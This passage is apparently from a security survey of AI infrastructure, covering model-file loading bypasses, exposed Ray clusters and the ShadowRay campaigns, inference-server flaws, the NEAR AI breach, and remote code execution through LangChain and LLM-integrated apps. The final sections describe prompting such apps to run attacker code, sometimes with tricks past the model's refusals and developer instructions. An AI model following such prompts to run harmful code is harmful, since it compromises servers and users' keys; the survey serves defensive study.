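Another defence is to restrict what a pickle can do when it loads. In 2022, PyTorch added a setting called weights_only. With it on, PyTorch still reads the pickle's instructions but calls only the functions on a short approved list. An approved list is safer than a list of banned functions because it also blocks functions that nobody has thought about.

The weights_only setting also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (project folders) that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function not on the setting's list of allowed functions. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some library developers respond by turning the setting off. For example, the loading function in flair, a text analysis library, disables it automatically. A flair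 model with over a million downloads also triggered a warning from Hugging Face's scanner, and the researchers had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that reads a library's source code and works out which functions its models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. It rejected 36 of 51 models from YOLO, a popular image recognition family. An attacker could still try to build an attack from the functions the library needs, though this is much harder than when any Python function can be used.

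PyTorch's users had little reason to doubt weights_only itself for more than two years, until two engineers at Alibaba Cloud noticed that it also accepted TorchScript, a separate PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, describe how they searched TorchScript's internals for flaws and eventually achieved RCE. The vulnerability is CVE-2025-32434, the example CVE given earlier. The approved list controlled pickle instructions, so it could not stop an attack that did not go through them. The PyTorch version that fixed the vulnerability was also the first to turn weights_only on by default. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) gives the vulnerability a severity of 9.3, but that score assumes the victim does nothing, when in practice someone has to load the file.

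Memory errors can also get around the list. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* describes a malicious file that corrupts memory under weights_only and might run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) reports a similar problem in which PyTorch used a size stated in the file without checking it, much as llama.cpp did with GGUF. PyTorch's security team closed that report as out of scope in January 2026. The article gives no CVE, so it is unclear whether this is the same flaw that version 2.10.0 fixed.

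Pradhan and colleagues also claim to have bypassed weights_only, which stopped only 39 of their 1,000 models that relied on an altered standard module. The need for the victim to first install a package from the attacker makes this less impressive, because installing it already puts the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The attack is still plausible, since many model pages tell users to install extra packages.

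The setting also protects only programs that use it. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reported that one of Hugging Face's own libraries could run code from a malicious model file. The developers have fixed the flaw.

### Keras and its safe mode

Keras stores a model's structure in JSON, a common text format for data, but the model file can also contain executable code. If a model includes a Lambda layer, which applies any Python function, the file contains that function's compiled code. JFrog describes how attackers could use such a layer to run code when the model is loaded, a flaw known as CVE-2024-3660. Keras 2.13 introduced a safe_mode setting, on by default, that blocks these layers from loading.

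Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around Keras's safe mode. In the first, the JSON named an ordinary Python function, such as one that runs system commands, as though it were a layer. Keras checked little more than whether the name referred to a function before calling it. In version 3.9, the developers responded by accepting names only from a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. But Keras's own modules included a function that turned safe mode off and another that loaded a model, so a malicious file could use the first to disable the protection and the second to load another model without it. The developers then required everything named in the file to be a proper Keras object and blocked several internal functions.

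The third bypass only required a model saved in Keras's older HDF5 format. If a user loaded one with safe_mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning. The setting gave an "illusion of security", according to OSV's advisory. Google's security team, which handled the report, declined to fix the flaw and said it no longer treated safe_mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and extended the protection to the old format in version 3.11.3.

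*SAI Security Advisory* (2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a later bypass in which a malicious pickle hidden among the weights in a Keras file ran even with safe_mode on. In April 2026, *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described another bypass in Keras 3.13.0. A layer loaded a separate TensorFlow model chosen by the attacker, and that model's code ran when the victim used the Keras model.

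Skops had the same weakness. It asks users to approve unfamiliar types before loading a model, but in one case it checked the name in two fields of the file and then used only one, so an attacker could put a harmless-looking name in the other. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that using JSON does not make a format safe. If a file can specify any function and its arguments, it can do much of what a pickle can. The LangChain flaw with saved objects is another example of this problem.

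### Safetensors and what it leaves out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to avoid the problem. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file consists of a short prefix, a JSON header and the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so a loader only has to read the header and copy the numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues report that independent auditors have examined it and that experts consider it secure. Many leading models now use it by default.

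Running a model requires both its weights and its architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. For a standard architecture, the user already has the code in a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. The model's repository includes a small configuration file with values such as the number of layers, which the library passes to its own code. This is safe as long as the file can contain only simple values and specify only architectures from a fixed set.

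Developers of a new architecture often put the Python code it needs in the repository next to the weights. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs, whatever the format of the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. Their example of a model loaded this way is DeepSeek-R1, from a well-known Chinese company, so a request to trust remote code is not in itself a sign of an attack.

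NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building language and speech models, set trust_remote_code to True in several of its import functions. Importing a Hugging Face model through them ran any Python code that came with it, without the user opting in. Cherny reported this in September 2025, and NVIDIA assigned it CVE-2025-33236 in February 2026.

Metadata, the descriptive information stored with the weights, can also lead to code execution. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found this in NeMo and two other libraries: Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses to forecast trends, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. All three used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. One of Hydra's functions creates an object from a name and arguments in a configuration. The libraries' developers meant it to create parts of a model, but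 it would call any Python function the configuration named. An attacker who edited the metadata could therefore run code, as with pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE.

Uni2TS and FlexTok accept weights only as safetensors, but this did not prevent the vulnerabilities. In Uni2TS, the attacker's text would be in the configuration file, and in FlexTok it could even be in the header of the safetensors file itself. The format worked as designed and only stored the text, which the library then treated as a function call.

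Unit 42 reported the vulnerabilities to the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now have fixes. NeMo 2.3.2 checks that a name begins with "nemo", then fetches the object and checks where it comes from. The second check is needed because NeMo's modules import other Python modules, which an attacker can reach through a name that begins with "nemo". Hydra's developers chose to block a list of dangerous names. Unit 42 found this blocklist easy to evade, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on it.

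By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. But more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format, and NeMo's flaw had probably existed since 2020. Unit 42 also counted over 100 Python libraries that Hugging Face models use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. Many of those probably use it safely, but each one that passes a file's metadata to Hydra needs to be checked separately.

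### How common are unsafe and malicious files?

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle. Those repositories had 2.1 billion monthly downloads, up from 500 million about two years earlier. However, about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures do not show which version people used. Repositories with only pickles accounted for more than 400 million.

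Newer models use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickles in 9.3%. The earlier figure is not directly comparable because it includes old models that people still download. Together, the two figures suggest that most developers have switched to safer formats while many older files remain in use. Some large companies still publish pickles, and the newer group includes files from NVIDIA and IBM, and one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

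Estimates of how many models are malicious vary widely. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Most of these issues are unlikely to be attacks, since the company's scanner also flags harmless Keras layers. Researchers who looked for malicious behaviour found far less. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793. Hugging Face labelled 21 files "Unsafe" among the recent popular models that Qin and colleagues studied, and the files with this label that the researchers tested were harmless.

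Some of the malicious models collect information about the victim's computer, some steal passwords, and others open a remote shell, as in the attack on Caffe. Two models that became known as "nullifAI" in 2025 each connected a remote shell to a fixed address. According to The Hacker News, they were probably demonstrations rather than part of an active campaign. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. The published cases so far include few confirmed victims, and popular models seem much safer than obscure ones.

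### Who should protect the user?

Framework maintainers mostly argue that a model is a program and that people should run it only if they trust its source. When Trail of Bits raised its concerns in January 2021, PyTorch's maintainers said they would consider adding warnings but that users were responsible for checking other people's models. They reviewed the models on PyTorch's hub for quality but did not carefully audit the code for security. PyTorch's current policy does not count the dangers of untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Like TensorFlow's, it advises people to run such models in a sandbox.

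This position makes technical sense because the new kinds of models that researchers want to share need new code, and a framework cannot reliably tell useful code from malicious code. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode in Python "isn't really possible". If maintainers treated every malicious pickle as a flaw in the framework, they would keep receiving reports that no patch could resolve.

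Trail of Bits objected that many users have no security training and may not understand the danger of a model file from an unknown source. It added that an attacker could insert code into a legitimate model's file while the published source code still looked harmless. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says developers should try to make their security policies match what users already assume. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) compares loading many kinds of model to installing a software package that runs a script. People may think of a model as data rather than software, even though it can also run code.

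Users seem to assume that a setting does what its name says. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models. With Keras's safe_mode off, 44 of them worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With it on, only 8 did, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The change was large, though the exact numbers may not apply more widely because the researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts. Siddiq and colleagues read over 600 online discussions among developers and also found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves.

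The maintainers' argument is convincing for ordinary pickles, which nobody now claims are safe to load from strangers. It is weaker for settings that are supposed to make loading safe. PyTorch's policy describes weights_only as "secure to our knowledge", so users can reasonably expect a fix when someone breaks it, as happened with CVE-2025-32434. The advice to trust only known sources also does not help much when another library has changed the setting. Someone who loaded a model through flair or the affected versions of NeMo might not have known that the protection was off, even after reading all of PyTorch's warnings.

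## Training platforms and inference servers open to the network, from 2023

Framework maintainers expect users to decide whose model files to trust. Similarly, the developers of many training platforms and inference servers assumed that only colleagues could connect, so their software did not require a password. PyTorch's feature for spreading work over many machines relies on the same assumption, as does communication between machines running vLLM. This assumption suits a research group whose computers are behind a firewall. But many companies ran such software on rented cloud machines that anyone on the internet could reach, and attackers began to look for them.

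### Ray's job interface

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. AI teams use it when a model is too large for one computer or would take too long to train on one. The company Anyscale maintains Ray and lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Machines running Ray together form a cluster. One machine, the head node, assigns the work, and a web page called the dashboard shows what each machine is doing.

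The dashboard's server also provides the Jobs API, which other programs use to submit work. A job can be a Python program or any operating system command. Ray did not check who submitted a job, so anyone who could connect to the dashboard could run commands on the cluster.

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray, some of them independently. One of the flaws, missing authentication, became CVE-2023-48022. Bishop Fox (2023) initially swapped that number with another Ray flaw's, which caused some early confusion.

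Anyscale fixed the other four but argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that none of the five was really a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, which the company described as "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". One of the flaws let an attacker run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address, but anyone able to do that could also submit the same code as a job, so the flaw gave an attacker no new ability. On this view, the trust boundary is the edge of the whole cluster, and operators are responsible for keeping untrusted users out.

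The company hadn't added a password because it feared that one would lead users to believe their clusters were secure when they weren't. It accepted that others could reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

Because Anyscale rejected the report, the CVE entry carries a "disputed" tag. The tag means only that somebody contests the entry, and the CVE programme does not decide who is right. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed entries, and the OSV database did not list this one despite its severity score of 9.8. Companies that relied on such tools got no warning, and they had no patched version to install.

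Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, also found that many ready-made templates for running Ray in the cloud made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing cloud software, encouraged the same setup. This weakens Anyscale's argument, because a developer can't fairly tell users to keep a service private if the installation instructions help make it public.

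### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers were already using the Jobs API to take over clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, at organizations including medical companies and universities. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, repeats Oligo's claim that this was the first known case of attackers exploiting flaws in AI infrastructure to reach AI workloads.

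The catalogue dates the campaign from September 2023, but the evidence for that date is weak. The earliest cryptocurrency miner Oligo noticed dates from February 21, 2024. An IP address involved in that attack had been accepting connections since September 5, 2023, before anyone published the flaw. This is consistent with an earlier break-in but does not prove one.

The attackers could reach sensitive data as well as processors. Oligo found passwords for production databases, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace a company's published models with malicious ones. Many machines also kept a history of their owners' commands, which sometimes contained passwords and could help an intruder decide where to look.

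Most of the clusters Oligo reported had cryptocurrency-mining software or remote shells on them. The company valued the machines at almost a billion dollars, citing rental prices of up to $858,480 a year each. That figure is the cost of the hardware, and the attackers probably earned far less from it. One of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

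Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign, also uncovered by Oligo. Different attackers, using the name IronErn440, had automated most of the work:

1. They sent a job to a large number of Ray addresses, telling each server to contact a web address that the attackers were watching. Any server that did so had run the command.
2. On those servers, they submitted a job that counted the processors and looked for GPUs.
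3. They told Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster.
4. The program mined cryptocurrency under the name of an ordinary system process. It used about 60% of the processors, so that the owner would be less likely to notice.
5. Every 15 minutes, each machine downloaded the latest version of the program from the attackers' page on GitLab, a code-hosting site.

The attackers entered clusters that had no password, then spread through each one using features that Ray's legitimate users need. Their program also shut down mining programs that other criminals had installed and blocked the websites those programs used. GitLab removed the attackers' page on November 5, 2025, but they had a new one on GitHub by November 10. When that page disappeared a week later, they replaced it the same day.

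Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack code, because the code contained needless messages and unusually thorough comments. This is plausible, but style alone doesn't prove it.

They also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number is only a rough guide, because some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption in the same article also describes the growth as tenfold, which does not fit a starting point of a few thousand. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but did not say how many.

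### Authentication comes to Ray

Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Ray can now reject any request that doesn't include a token, a secret that all the machines in a cluster share.

Ray 2.52.0 left token authentication off unless the operator changed a setting. Saglam (2025) had announced for Anyscale, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, that the feature would be "opt-out", which normally means on by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats the disabled default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3.

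Meanwhile, another flaw showed that a private network does not always keep strangers out. CVE-2025-62593 allowed a web page to attack a copy of Ray on a developer's own laptop, even if nobody else could connect to the laptop. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how. Browsers describe themselves in every request they send, usually starting with the word "Mozilla", and Ray rejected requests that started this way. But Firefox and Safari let a page's code change the description. (Chrome does not, so the attack did not work there.)

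The attacker also had to get around a browser rule that stops a page from one site interacting freely with another. They could do this with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name leads first to the attacker's server and then to the victim's own computer. Because the name is the same both times, the browser treats the two as one site. A developer running Ray only had to open a malicious page, or one showing a malicious advertisement, for the attacker to run commands on the developer's computer.

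Ray 2.52.0 also fixed this flaw. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Requiring a token also blocks the attack, since a web page cannot read it, but at that point users still had to turn that feature on.

Ray's default has since started to change. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for clusters that a Python program starts on its own machine. In that version, a head node that an operator starts by hand still runs without authentication if it finds no token, but it logs a warning. Version 2.61 requires tokens for every cluster. According to that version's documentation, a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication.

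Anyscale was right that a password is no substitute for a private network. Ray's tokens never expire, and without encryption an eavesdropper could copy them as they cross the network. But its fear that a password would make users careless about isolation is hard to reconcile with the number of open servers. Many operators evidently had not isolated their servers at all, and a token would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* now lists the flaw but still marks it as disputed, with a note that users of newer versions can choose to use tokens.

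### MLflow and other training platforms

Programs that organize training had many undisputed flaws. In 2024, JFrog reported 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine learning projects. The company cited MLflow, an open-source program that records training experiments and stores the finished models, as a sign of how immature this software was. MLflow had received 15 critical CVEs in two years, while Jenkins, a long-established program for building and testing ordinary software, had received two.

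The comparison is suggestive, but CVE counts also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, as they did for TensorFlow and PyTorch. Jenkins is also much older, so researchers had probably found many of its easier-to-find flaws before the count began.

A 2023 flaw in MLflow, CVE-2023-1177, let attackers read files on the MLflow server, which did not require a login by default. An attacker could register a model, give a folder on the server as its location, and then request the files in that folder. These might include the passwords for the company's cloud storage. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.2.1.

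A server that stores models is especially valuable to an attacker because other machines trust what it sends them. JFrog describes how an intruder can add code to a stored model, which then runs whenever a data scientist or automated system loads the model. If the insurer kept its claims model on such a server, one break-in could spread to the computers of everyone who worked on the model.

JFrog found two ways for an ordinary user to become an administrator of such a system. One was in Weave, a Weights & Biases tool for tracking applications built on language models. Weave let users download files from one permitted folder. It checked that the requested path began with that folder, but it did not account for "..", which means "go up one level". A user could therefore read any file on the server, including one that held administrators' keys in plain text. Weave 0.50.8 fixed this.

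The other was in the cloud service of ZenML, which manages the steps of training a model. Customers belong to organizations, each with its own servers. A user could create an administrator role inside their own organization but apply it to somebody else's server, because the service checked the user's rights over the organization but not over the server. An attacker with view-only permission on a victim's server could therefore take control of it. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly. It received no CVE because it affected only the company's own service.

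In Mage, a tool for moving and transforming data, deleting a user could increase that person's access. Mage has a command line in the browser that only users with certain roles may open. The server checked that the visitor's login token was valid, then looked up the user's role. If an administrator had deleted the user, there was no role to check, and the server ran the commands. Tokens remained valid for 30 days by default.

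Deep Lake, a database for AI applications, inserted the name of a requested dataset into an operating system command, so a second command attached to the name would also run. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 3.9.11.

### ShadowMQ and its copies

A large model often needs several GPUs or machines, so inference servers split the work among processes that exchange messages. Many use ZeroMQ, a library that sends messages through connections called sockets. In its Python version, the function recv_pyobj receives bytes and passes them directly to pickle, which rebuilds the object they describe. As with model files, the bytes can specify code to run. If the socket accepts messages from anyone, an attacker can use one to take over the server.

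Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this function in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, in 2024. It then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The developers responded in different ways:

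| Software | CVE | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
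| SGLang | None | | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | | No fix when Oligo published |

Replacing pickle removes the danger. NVIDIA's check keeps pickle but restricts who can send pickled data, so it protects the server only as long as the key stays secret.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, so this count is a poor guide to how many inference servers were at risk. Oligo says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers. An intruder already inside an organization's network could also reach sockets that were not exposed to the internet.

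In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) described the same combination in KTransformers, another program for running language models. One of its modes accepted messages from any network without authentication and passed them to pickle. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports another case in LMDeploy, fixed in version 0.16.0. LMDeploy checked that each message contained the right type of object only after pickle had rebuilt the object, by which time any malicious code would already have run.

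On October 7, 2026, vuln.today listed a critical flaw of this kind in LMCache, software that lets inference servers save and reuse their work on earlier prompts. LMCache's messages used msgpack, the format that Modular had adopted as its fix. But msgpack lets developers define their own data types, and LMCache passed the contents of one such type to pickle, so using the safer format did not prevent the flaw.

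By default, LMCache accepts messages only from its own machine, so the flaw is exposed only if the operator sets it up to run across several machines. The official container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) run it with administrator rights, which would make a successful attack worse. The listing marks the flaw as patched and reports no public exploit code.

### Files and images from strangers

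In 2024, the security company Wiz found a flaw in how Ollama, an application for running models on one's own computer, downloaded models. Ollama gets them from a registry, a server that identifies each file by its digest, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Ollama used the digest as part of the saved file's name without checking that it was valid. A malicious registry could send a path instead, and Ollama would write the file wherever the path led. An attacker could run code by overwriting the right system file.

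This flaw, CVE-2024-37032, is another path traversal, and it was serious, again, because Ollama required no password. Anyone who could connect to Ollama could make it download a model from any registry. A normal installation accepted connections only from its own computer, but the version for Docker, a system for running software in containers, accepted them from any network and ran with administrator rights. Ollama 0.1.34 fixed the flaw.

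Servers for models that accept pictures and video have to decode files from strangers, which exposes them to the kind of memory errors that researchers found in OpenCV in 2016 and 2017. In vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 combined such an error with a leaked memory address. If a user sent an invalid image, the server replied with the image library's full error message, which contained the address. ASLR randomizes memory locations to make memory errors harder to exploit, but the leak cut the number of possible locations an attacker had to guess from billions to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a memory error in a video decoder that came with OpenCV and run code on the server. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

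### Valid requests that harm other users

All these attacks need abnormal input, such as a pickle or a broken image. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for harm caused by valid requests that arrive at the wrong moment, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. The danger comes from two techniques that speed up inference servers.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it relates the latest one to all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called its key and its value. These lists don't change, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. Prompts that begin with the same text, such as the insurer's system prompt, can share the cached lists for that text.

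The other technique is batching. GPUs are most efficient when they do many similar calculations at once, so the server processes several users' requests together. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, and some users cancel or lose their connection halfway. The server has to track which parts of the cache belong to which request. If it makes a mistake, the model may answer one claims handler's question using cached values left over from another's.

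A test that sends one request at a time cannot reveal such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore built GRIEF, a fuzzer whose inputs are traces, or timed lists of events. A trace might send two requests a few milliseconds apart, cancel one of them and then send a third. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different traces. For example, it could join a part that fills the cache to one that sends a burst of requests. It monitors delays, memory use and the cache while the server runs, and prioritises traces that strain the server.

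GRIEF also has to recognize wrong answers. It looks for signs of trouble such as long delays, garbled text and memory that the server never frees. It then replays the suspicious trace with the model set to always pick the most likely token. The replay should produce the same text, but tiny rounding differences can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. To rule this out, GRIEF finds the first position p at which the texts differ and calculates

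Δ = L_p(y′_p) − L_p(y_p)

where y_p is the original token, y′_p is the token in the replay, and L_p is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token during the replay. If the original token is still among the most likely ones and Δ is below a small threshold, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless. With probabilities of 41% and 40%, for example, Δ is only about 0.02. If the replay gives its own token 90% and the original 0.1%, Δ is about 6.8, and something other than rounding must have changed the answer.

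The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They report 15 vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 10, with two CVEs so far. The paper's summary table lists only 13: seven that corrupt data or mix up requests, four that slow the server down and two that crash or hang it. The developers confirmed all seven in the first group.

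Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of one of these seven, CVE-2026-7141, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug, ten times each. The normal request did not affect the answers. The trigger changed some of them, and the new answers were usually fluent and well formatted, so a user would have no reason to suspect them. Sometimes the model confidently gave a wrong number, and at other times it reasoned in circles or answered first and justified the answer afterwards.

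An attacker could spoil answers this way but not choose what they said. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, each affected answer stayed exactly the same. This is also evidence against the bug leaking the trigger's text to other users, although the paper elsewhere describes one wrong value as copied from another request.

The worst slowdown was in vLLM. Eight simulated users sent ordinary requests while one attacker repeatedly sent a valid but awkward one, never more than one at a time. Before the attack, the users completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47 minutes of the attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a typical wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and service returned to normal when the attacker stopped. Zhao and colleagues report that the delay increased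 1,361-fold. The typical waits give a ratio closer to 1,550, so the reported figure probably comes from a different run or measure. Both figures understate the damage because they leave out the requests that never received a first token, which were most of them.

GRIEF took about two minutes to find a crash in SGLang involving LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a particular task. When requests for different adapters arrived in a burst while the cache was nearly full, SGLang lost track of which adapters it had loaded, then shut down. The server handled some further requests normally before it failed, so its logs contained little evidence of the cause. The researchers could crash a fresh server in about ten seconds by replaying the full trace of 53 events that GRIEF had saved.

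The tests used a small model on a fast GPU with enough capacity, so overload does not explain the failures. An attacker needs permission to use the server. For an insurer whose only users are its own employees, the main risk is probably an accidental mix-up. A company that sells access to a shared server faces more risk, since any customer could be the attacker.

### The NEAR AI breach

In November 2026, an attacker broke into one such company, NEAR AI, which sells access to AI models and promises that even its staff cannot read customers' prompts. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, says that the attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure.

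The attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some account balances for about 100 users of Private Chat, a service that NEAR AI was already retiring. They also accessed 18 customers' agents on an older system and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two other customers' keys for the company's cloud service appeared in logs that the attacker could read. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

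On November 8, the attacker could also have read requests as the compromised server processed them, including requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode. The company does not say whether the attacker did. It revoked the exposed keys, replaced its other credentials and installed a fix on all its inference servers.

NEAR AI does not give a CVE number for the flaw. A few weeks earlier, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) had described a critical flaw in an optional SGLang debugging feature, which accepted instructions without a password and could run them as code. Nothing published connects that flaw to the breach. NEAR AI says it reported the flaw behind the breach to SGLang's developers, which suggests it believed they did not already know about it.

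The confidential mode uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory called an enclave or trusted execution environment. This area is encrypted, so neither the machine's owner nor an intruder who controls its operating system can read its contents. Customers can also use the hardware to verify which software is running there.

The 18 agents ran outside any such area, so it could not have protected them. The inference server and SGLang both ran inside one, but SGLang has to process each prompt in readable form, so an attacker who runs code through it is inside the protected area and can read the same data. The hardware's proof does not prevent this, because it confirms only that the server is running the published software, including any flaws in it.

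## Orchestration frameworks that execute what they are sent, from 2023

An orchestration framework acts on a model's output, often by running code, whereas an inference server only has to return text. An attacker can therefore get the model to write harmful code, which the framework then runs. Some frameworks also accept code directly through their web interface, so the attacker doesn't need the model. Most of LangChain's early flaws were exploited through the model, while the worst flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, were conventional software flaws that didn't depend on it.

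### LangChain's mathematics chain

Language models of early 2023 often got arithmetic wrong, so LangChain's developers had the model write a calculation and let Python do the sums. They called this feature LLMMathChain. If a claims handler asked for 85% of a $23,450 repair bill, it worked roughly like this:

1. LangChain put the question into a prompt that told the model to turn it into Python code.
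2. The model replied with a short program that multiplied 23,450 by 0.85 and printed the result.
3. LangChain passed the program to exec, a Python function that runs any code it receives.
4. The printed number, 19,932.5, became the answer.

Nothing between steps 2 and 3 checked that the program did only arithmetic. An attacker could ask in plain English for code that read the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys, and the model would translate the request into Python. OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and lists versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable.

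NVIDIA's security testers confirmed this flaw and two similar ones. One was in a LangChain feature that sent requests to web services. An attacker could use it to send requests from the server to addresses that outsiders cannot normally reach (server-side request forgery, or SSRF). The other was in a feature that let the model write database queries, so an attacker could get it to write harmful ones (SQL injection).

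According to Wiz, LangChain's contributors first proposed replacing exec with eval, which evaluates a single expression. That would have left most of the danger in place, because a single expression can still call a function that runs commands. They instead chose numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions.

### How many frameworks ran the model's code?

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for the same mistake elsewhere. Their tool, LLMSmith, traces calls backward from dangerous functions such as exec until it reaches a function that application developers would use. It found 51 such chains of calls in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could run an attacker's code. The chains averaged two to six functions in length, depending on the framework, so the flaws were fairly obvious. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities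 in all. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 CVEs followed.

The team then looked for public web applications built on these frameworks. They found 24 working applications by searching GitHub for code that used six of the vulnerable functions, and another 27 by searching app directories and social media for similar products.

LLMSmith tested each application through its ordinary text box. It first checked whether the application actually ran code or the model made up a result, then whether the application could connect to the internet. Finally, it tried to make the application download and run a script that opened a remote shell. The attacks worked on 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen ran the researchers' code, and 14 of those gave them a remote shell. In nine of the 16, the attack needed an extra trick to get past the model's refusals, the developers' instructions or a restriction on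 the code.

The one-in-three success rate is probably too high for AI applications in general, because the team picked applications that seemed likely to run code. The attacks succeeded on 58% of the open-source applications and 11% of the others. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to being able to read the source code. But how they chose the applications may also explain it, because they picked the open-source ones for their use of vulnerable functions, while nine of the 27 others could not run code.

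An attacker who controls the server can also harm its other users, which a jailbreak normally cannot do. On their own copy of a real application, the researchers changed the program to send them every API key that users typed in. It kept answering questions as usual, so a victim would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Fuzzing with plain English

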